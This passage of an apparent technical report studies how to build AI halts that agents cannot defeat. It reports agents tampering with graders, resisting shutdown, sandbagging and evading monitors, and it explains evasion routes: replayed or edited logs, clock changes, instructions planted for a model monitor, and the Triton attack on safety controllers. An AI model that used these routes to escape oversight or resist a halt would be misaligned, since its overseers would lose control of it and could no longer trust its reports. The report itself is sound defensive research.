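The models were trying to get credit for a solved task, and the grader was an obstacle, so the attempts do not show that they were trying to escape human control. An experiment could test this explanation by telling the models that graders would not read the records. If the tampering stopped, its purpose was probably to influence the score. That result would still not show what the models would do if a halt, rather than a grader, kept them from finishing a task.

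OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that its newer model, Astra, is harder to monitor. Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks.

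These tests measure what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor, not how often it would try to on its own. However, part of the decline appeared without such instructions. According to the model's system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard tests found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier models. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and took this to indicate that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

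OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be due to poorer detection. For example, if both models misbehaved 100 times but a monitor caught 80 cases from Sol and 40 from Astra, the flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the possibility of poorer detection is a reason to check the comparison using signals the model does not write, rather than to reject it.

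*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also cites 2025 tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which AI systems resisted shutdown.

Results from a test designed to provoke resistance show that it can happen under those conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary use or whether a model has a lasting aim of staying switched on. An agent's ability to interfere still matters to someone designing a halt, even if agents are rarely inclined to use it, because a person could hijack a capable agent with hidden instructions and direct it to interfere.

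### The Triton attack

People have already attacked an automatic halt in this way. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers are separate from the equipment that runs the plant and are meant to shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute and says that Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

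Taking over the controllers would not have caused an accident by itself. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that uses another name for Triton, explains that a properly working plant keeps working when its safety system is degraded. The danger comes if something then goes wrong with the plant. Attackers who could also disrupt the plant could disable the halt and then cause such a problem themselves, so the two failures would coincide every time.

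The attack failed because Triton contained mistakes. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the shutdown followed a check that compared the application code in redundant units. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, had moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

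This halt was needless by the usual definition, because the plant was not in danger, but it led investigators to the attackers. An operator who treats every halt without a visible danger as a nuisance, and restarts at once, could discard the only evidence of interference. Investigating needless halts therefore has a further benefit that a simple count of lost production leaves out.

After the attack in August, the attackers got into one of the plant's file servers again to collect information about how the plant had responded. Engineers who repair a passive fault, such as a short circuit, can expect the same repair to keep working against that fault, but after interference they have to consider that the attacker may know about the repair.

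The case also shows the limits of authentication. Newer versions of the controllers accept only signed programs, but ICS-CERT points out that the certificates needed for signing were on the engineers' workstation. An attacker who controlled the workstation could therefore sign a malicious program that the controller would accept.

Triton is a precedent for this type of attack, but it is weak evidence of how likely an AI agent is to attempt one. The attackers were people with a long-term plan and knowledge of one kind of controller, while most AI agents have narrower tasks and less time. But the attackers had to break in from outside, and an AI agent often starts with an account on a machine close to its monitor. The credentials that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026 included some for a monitoring tool, though OpenAI does not say in its account that the agents used them to disable it.

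### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes responding differently to accidents than to AI systems that deliberately undermine control, because an adversary can adapt. The proposal concerns catastrophic incidents, in which regaining control would be extremely costly.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that operators install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that suspend stock trading during a crash. If many AI systems are competing for the same resource faster than people can intervene, separating them ends the problem. For adversarial incidents, people would authorise increasingly severe measures one at a time. They might start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, then cut networks and, in the worst case, shut off electricity. Each measure would stay in force until people had verified that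 the threat was gone.

Deliberate escalation makes the most sense for the most severe measures. Cutting off electricity could endanger billions of people, so a false alarm might be as bad as many real incidents. An adversary could also learn what triggers an automatic breaker and set it off. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic breakers for shutdowns on that scale, except in extreme cases where people may have lost the ability to respond.

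The proposal is hard to apply to smaller halts because an operator has to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before choosing a response, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. The paper notes that interactions among many AI systems can resemble adversarial action even when no system intends it. When OpenAI's staff traced the network scan in June 2026, the alert showed what the agents were doing but not why.

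Waiting to find out whether the agent altered the channel can be risky, because the agent keeps acting while staff decide. Closer monitoring, one of the mildest measures against an adversarial agent, may not help if it relies on a channel the agent has already altered.

For a single session or evaluation, the operator can avoid this delay by halting automatically in both cases and using the cause to decide when to restart. If the agent may have altered the logs, the halt should latch rather than clear until someone has used records the agent could not reach to find out what it changed. This keeps Gruetzemacher's distinction but applies it to the reset, when there is more time to investigate.

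Gruetzemacher also says that a breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This applies halt on loss to the equipment that carries out the halt, as well as to the monitoring link. It works only if something detects the compromise. At the petrochemical plant, the controllers detected an anomaly because the attackers' software had bugs.

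## Keeping the halt out of the AI system's reach

An operator can protect a halt from interference by putting it on equipment that the AI system cannot change, or by designing the system so that it gains nothing from interfering. Engineers already use physical and cryptographic barriers against human attackers, while the work on incentives consists mostly of mathematical models.

### Separate machines and one-way links

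Separation means running the monitor, its logs and the actuator on accounts, machines and networks that the AI system cannot write to. The system then cannot edit a log, stop the monitor or reset a halt, even if it gains full control of its own machine.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a group of AI agents that operate household devices. One agent runs on its own computer and records the others' messages in a shared history. It has no passwords for the devices and gives no commands, so someone who hijacked it could not use it to switch anything on. They could still cause trouble, because the other agents use the history to decide which commands are out of date.

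The stop command has to be outside the agent's reach too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, argues that telling an agent to stop does little if it can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation stops a team of agents and checks that they have lost access. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt anything from one request to a whole company account. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. But the halt can work only on systems that check those credentials, so an agent that has stolen an engineer's password might get around it.

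Storing logs on a separate system protects an entry only after it has left the agent's machine. If the machine sends its log once a minute and the agent acts every five seconds, an agent that takes over the machine could erase the records of up to 12 actions. An operator can close this gap by routing every tool request through a separate gateway that records the request before carrying it out.

Where possible, the logs should travel over a one-way link such as a data diode, an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. Because nothing can travel back, an agent cannot use the log connection to explore the monitor's machine. However, the receiver also cannot request a lost record, so the sender has to number its records and send each one more than once. The halt command needs its own route, for example from the monitor to a network switch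 that the agent cannot log in to.

A data diode does not filter what passes through it. If the monitor is a language model, an agent could write an instruction in its session record for the monitor to report that all is well. The monitor might follow it even though the agent cannot reach the monitor's machine.

Separating the halt from the AI system works only if the two share nothing an agent could exploit, which is hard to establish. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in July 2026, but they all used the same package service. Outside testers can help find such connections. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

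The main drawback is slower work. Staff have to maintain a second set of accounts and machines, and agents that write much of a company's code can no longer change its monitoring software freely. The company could still let the agents propose changes for a person to review.

### Measurements from outside the system

Even a well-separated monitor can receive false data if the data come from software the agent controls. Those data can be checked against measurements taken outside the agent's machine.

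Suppose a machine has eight processors, each using 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. The machine's own list of jobs shows five busy processors, so all eight together should use 3,800 watts. If an external meter reads 4,400, a sixth processor is probably running something not on the list. The agent could alter the list, but it could not change the meter's reading without changing how much electricity the processors use.

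Suppose a group of machines normally sends out 50 gigabytes a day, and a separate device cuts their network connection at 65. An agent staying under the limit would need at least 67 days to copy out a terabyte of model weights, because normal traffic leaves only 15 gigabytes a day to spare. The device would not detect the theft of a password, which takes up a few dozen bytes.

These measurements work only if the agent cannot reach the meter or the computer that stores its readings, and if the operator knows what normal use looks like. Changing workloads cause false alarms, and widening the limits to reduce them lets an agent hide more activity. External measurements are therefore most useful for detecting large hidden jobs and bulk copying, which are also among the activities an operator most needs to stop.

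### Leases

A lease is permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. It builds the rule of halting on loss into the permission itself, so an agent cannot keep running by blocking a stop command. A lease works in four steps:

1. **Issue.** The system requests permission and includes a new random number. The issuer decides what to allow, such as one evaluation on 20 machines for ten minutes.
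2. **Sign.** The issuer adds a digital signature that covers the random number and the terms. The machine can check the signature but lacks the secret key needed to produce one.
3. **Expire.** When the time runs out, a component outside the agent's control stops the job.
4. **Renew.** Before that happens, the system sends another request with another random number. A copy of an old lease does not work, because it contains the wrong number.

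The component that enforces the lease needs a clock the agent cannot change. The agent that changed its environment's clock to complete a training task could have kept a lease from expiring the same way.

HearthNet uses leases for individual commands. Each lease names the agent and device, limits the command and gives an expiry time. It also identifies the version of the shared history the decision was based on, so a command approved before the situation changed no longer works. In a trial with four agents and about ten devices, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid leases, and it rejected no valid ones. Checking a lease nearly always took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

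Five successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a check that failed a third of the time would still pass five trials in a row about 13% of the time. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents may crash but do not attack the system. The agent that issues the leases is a language model, so anyone who hijacked it could approve anything.

A shorter lease stops an agent sooner but causes more needless halts. For the table, we assume 100 network outages a year, averaging ten minutes, with exponentially distributed lengths, so longer outages are rarer. We also assume that the agent acts once every five seconds and renews its lease every few seconds. An outage therefore halts the agent only if the outage lasts about as long as the lease or longer.

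| Lease length | Most actions after the last renewal | Needless halts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 | 90 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 37 |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 0.25 |

Real networks sometimes have much longer outages than this distribution predicts, and an outage of 12 hours would halt the system under any of these leases.

An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by also sending a stop command as soon as an alarm proves genuine. The lease length then matters only if the command does not get through. OpenAI's Control Room similarly combines stop commands with leases, since its briefly stored permissions act as very short leases.

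### Chips that need a licence

A software lease restricts only machines that check it, so someone could copy a model to a machine that doesn't and run it there without a lease. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the check into AI chips.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, for example by refusing to renew the licence of a smuggled chip.

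Many chips already have some of the necessary parts, but manufacturers rarely design them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the chips secure enough. It suggested starting with software updates, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally chips that resist it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout each chip. Each block's allowance is zero when the chip is switched on, and a valid licence raises it. Every authorised operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The block needs no clock because its allowance is measured in operations rather than hours. Petrie chose permission that runs out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to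 a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Each block does something the chip needs, such as directing data, so an attacker would have to get past nearly all the blocks without damaging the chip. An attacker with an independent 99.9% chance of getting past each of 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting past them all. The blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a large AI chip. Identical blocks could share a flaw that lets an attacker past all of them, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs.

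The same multiplication makes needless halts more likely. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing and stopping its part of the chip, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks will have such a failure each year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects ordinary chip-design methods to reduce this risk.

Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of it could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate before the key can be used, and keeping backups in different places.

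Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop a data centre. Such a licence could eventually stop a stolen chip, but it would expire far too late to stop a misbehaving agent, so a data centre would also need short software leases.

Chip licensing of this kind remains a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as an option governments and developers might later choose if the risks warrant it. Current measures focus on tracking chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors.

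The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make chipmakers track their advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Tracking would give a licence issuer useful information, but it would not stop a chip from running.

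### What the issuer of a lease has to know

Petrie leaves open how the issuer decides whether to renew a licence. For an automatic halt, that decision matters as much as the lease itself. If the issuer relies on a monitor that the agent has deceived, the issuer will keep renewing the agent's lease.

The issuer must also distinguish "no danger" from "no information". If it renews every lease unless the monitor raises an alarm, it will keep renewing them when the monitor breaks down or loses contact, because no alarm arrives. The system then keeps running, even though it would halt if it lost contact with the issuer. To avoid this, the issuer should renew a lease only when it receives recent evidence that monitoring works.

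For a ten-minute lease, that evidence could include the following:

- the identity of the job and the model, and the machines they are using
- confirmation that the monitor has read every numbered log record up to the last minute
- a recent test record that raised an alarm as expected
- network traffic, measured by a separate device, that matches the traffic in the logs

Requiring more evidence causes more needless halts. If each of the four checks independently fails by mistake once in 1,000 renewals, about 0.4% of renewals fail. With a renewal every ten minutes, that is roughly one needless halt every two days. The issuer should therefore repeat a failed check before letting the lease expire.

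Frequent renewal does not compensate for a monitor that cannot recognise a particular danger. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to detect each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and detected only eight every time. If each chance had independently carried a 50% probability of detection, it would have missed only about one attack in 1,000 all ten times. An issuer that relied on the same monitor at every renewal would have renewed the lease all ten times in half of these cases.

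### Secret variations that expose replayed data

An attacker can deceive a monitor by recording real readings while the system is running normally and playing them back later. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, did this while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

In 2009, control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence, now called physical watermarking, against replayed sensor recordings. The controller adds small, secret random variations to its commands. These variations affect the equipment, so they should appear in the sensor readings. A replayed recording contains the variations from when it was made, which do not match the current ones.

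Suppose a controller heats a water tank. Every minute it turns the heater slightly up or down at random, which raises or lowers the next temperature reading by 0.1 degrees. Noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, so a single reading is weak evidence of whether the readings are genuine. The checker multiplies each reading's deviation from the expected temperature by +1 if the heater was turned up and by −1 if it was turned down, and averages the results. The average should be close to 0.1 if the readings are genuine and close to 0 if they are a recording.

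If the checker raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.05, it makes the wrong decision about 5% of the time after 100 readings and less than 0.1% of the time after 400. Doubling the variation gives the same accuracy in a quarter of the time but makes the temperature less steady. In Mo and Sinopoli's model, the loss in control performance rises with the square of the variation's size, so doubling the variation quadruples the loss.

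The method assumes that the attacker cannot see the variations. An attacker who can read the commands and knows how the tank responds could calculate convincing false readings.

An operator can apply the idea to a computer fairly directly by varying the processors' speed in a secret pattern and looking for that pattern in the electricity meter's readings. A recording of earlier readings would not contain it. For network logs, a separate program could send harmless messages at secret, random times, and the monitor could check that they appear in the log. This would expose an agent that replaced today's log with yesterday's.

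The method works less well against an agent that edits a log. A temperature reading is a single number that depends on everything affecting the water, while a log is a list of separate entries. An agent knows which connections are its own, so it can delete the incriminating entry and leave the secret messages in place. Numbering the entries before the agent can reach them, or comparing the log with a separate traffic count, would protect better.

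Putting the variation in the agent's instructions doesn't help much either. Suppose the operator asks the agent to include a random number in its next progress report. The number shows only that the report is recent, because the agent has to read the number to include it and can put it in a false report as easily as a true one.

### The Off-Switch Game

The remedies described so far assume that an AI system might resist a halt, and they aim to make that resistance fail. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to accept a halt. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

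Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the off switch enabled.

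The advantage comes from what the human knows. If the human chose by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random stop to a lightning strike, because the robot learns nothing from it about whether the action was good.

The advantage also disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If that value is +10, asking gains nothing, and it lowers the expected value if the human might stop the robot by mistake. The table shows how often the human can choose wrongly before waiting stops being the best option, assuming that mistakes are equally likely for good and bad actions.

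| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting if the human is always right | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, a robot facing a less reliable human would switch itself off. In the other rows, it would bypass the human and act, so overconfidence makes a robot harder to stop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from messages. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

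Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty makes it defer more but accomplish less. Making the robot as uncertain as possible is therefore not a solution. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot that could learn the action's value elsewhere might disable the switch, learn the value, and then decide for itself.

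The model further assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values:

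| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with the old system refuses because the average value of running the code is −1, and a human with the new system agrees because the average is +2. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can raise it to 1.75 by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code. So even an assistant that shares the human's goals and works with a perfectly rational human can have a reason to bypass the off switch.

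If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could make the right choice every time and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, the assistant defers less with limited communication than with none. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. So a better monitor does not necessarily give an AI system more reason to accept a halt.

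These results apply to systems designed to pursue a human's interests under uncertainty, and do not show that today's AI agents reason this way. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool a scorer, and an agent with that aim has no reason to treat a halt as useful information about what people want.

### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid halts without reasoning about them, if halts reduce the rewards it receives in training. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted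 it to fetch the boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not bias what it eventually learns, so that it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own choices, not as part of the task.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a situation from the best action available next. A robot outside in the rain could still have carried a box if nobody had stopped it, so Q-learning continues to value going outside at 1. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, even if an interruption forced it, and values going outside at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by having it learn from the action the agent would have chosen on its own.

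Their proof requires the agent to explore every situation often enough to learn, which constant interruptions could prevent. They therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, especially early on. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions after 100 visits to a situation and 1% after 10,000. Each ignored interruption is a missed halt, so this schedule is suitable only where early mistakes do little harm.

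Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted sessions out of the training data can also introduce a bias. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 training sessions and a monitor halts 80 of them. If the developer discards those 80, the agent still learns from the 20 in which it cheated without being caught.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their result could easily extend to policy search, a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly train language-model agents with methods of this kind, which the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover.

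### When the stop signal may not arrive

Both lines of research assume that the stop signal works. In the Off-Switch Game, the human's decision always reaches the robot. Orseau and Armstrong's analysis begins after someone has pressed the button or the agent has received a signed message.

If the link instead sometimes loses the human's decision, the robot can treat silence as an order to stop or as permission to continue. The table gives the value of waiting under each rule for two of the earlier cases.

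| Decisions lost | Meaning of silence | Action has a 60% chance of being good | Action has a 90% chance of being good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | Stop | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 10% | Continue | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| All | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| All | Continue | −2 | 7 |

Like the lightning strike, a broken link gives the robot no information about the action, so the robot falls back on its own estimate. If it thinks the action is probably bad, it stops, but if it is 90% confident that the action is good, it does better to continue. A well-meaning but confident robot has no reason to halt when the link fails, so the operator has to impose a rule that it halt from outside, for example with a lease.

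An unreliable link can even give the robot a reason to bypass the halt. In the 90% case, acting without asking is worth 7. If silence means "stop" and the link loses more than about 22% of decisions, waiting is worth less than 7. A reliable link therefore reduces needless halts and also preserves the robot's reason to wait.

If someone has instead tampered with the monitor so that it falsely shows every action as good, the human approves everything. In the 60% case, waiting is then worth −2, the same as acting without asking. A robot that shared the human's goals would have reason to get the monitor repaired, but a system with other goals might have done the tampering itself.

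Safe interruptibility has a different weakness. A safely interruptible agent gains nothing from avoiding halts, but it may still damage the monitoring channel for another reason. Suppose the program that sends the agent's logs to the monitor slows the agent down, and switching the program off raises the agent's reward by 5%. The agent may learn to switch it off to work faster, and the monitor then receives no logs and raises no alarms.

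Halting when the monitoring signal is lost would stop the agent each time it switched off the monitoring program. But a safely interruptible agent learns as if halts did not happen, so it would switch the program off again in the next session. The developer could penalise the agent for doing so, but this might teach it to make the program fail in a way the penalty does not cover. Running the program on a machine the agent cannot reach avoids the problem.
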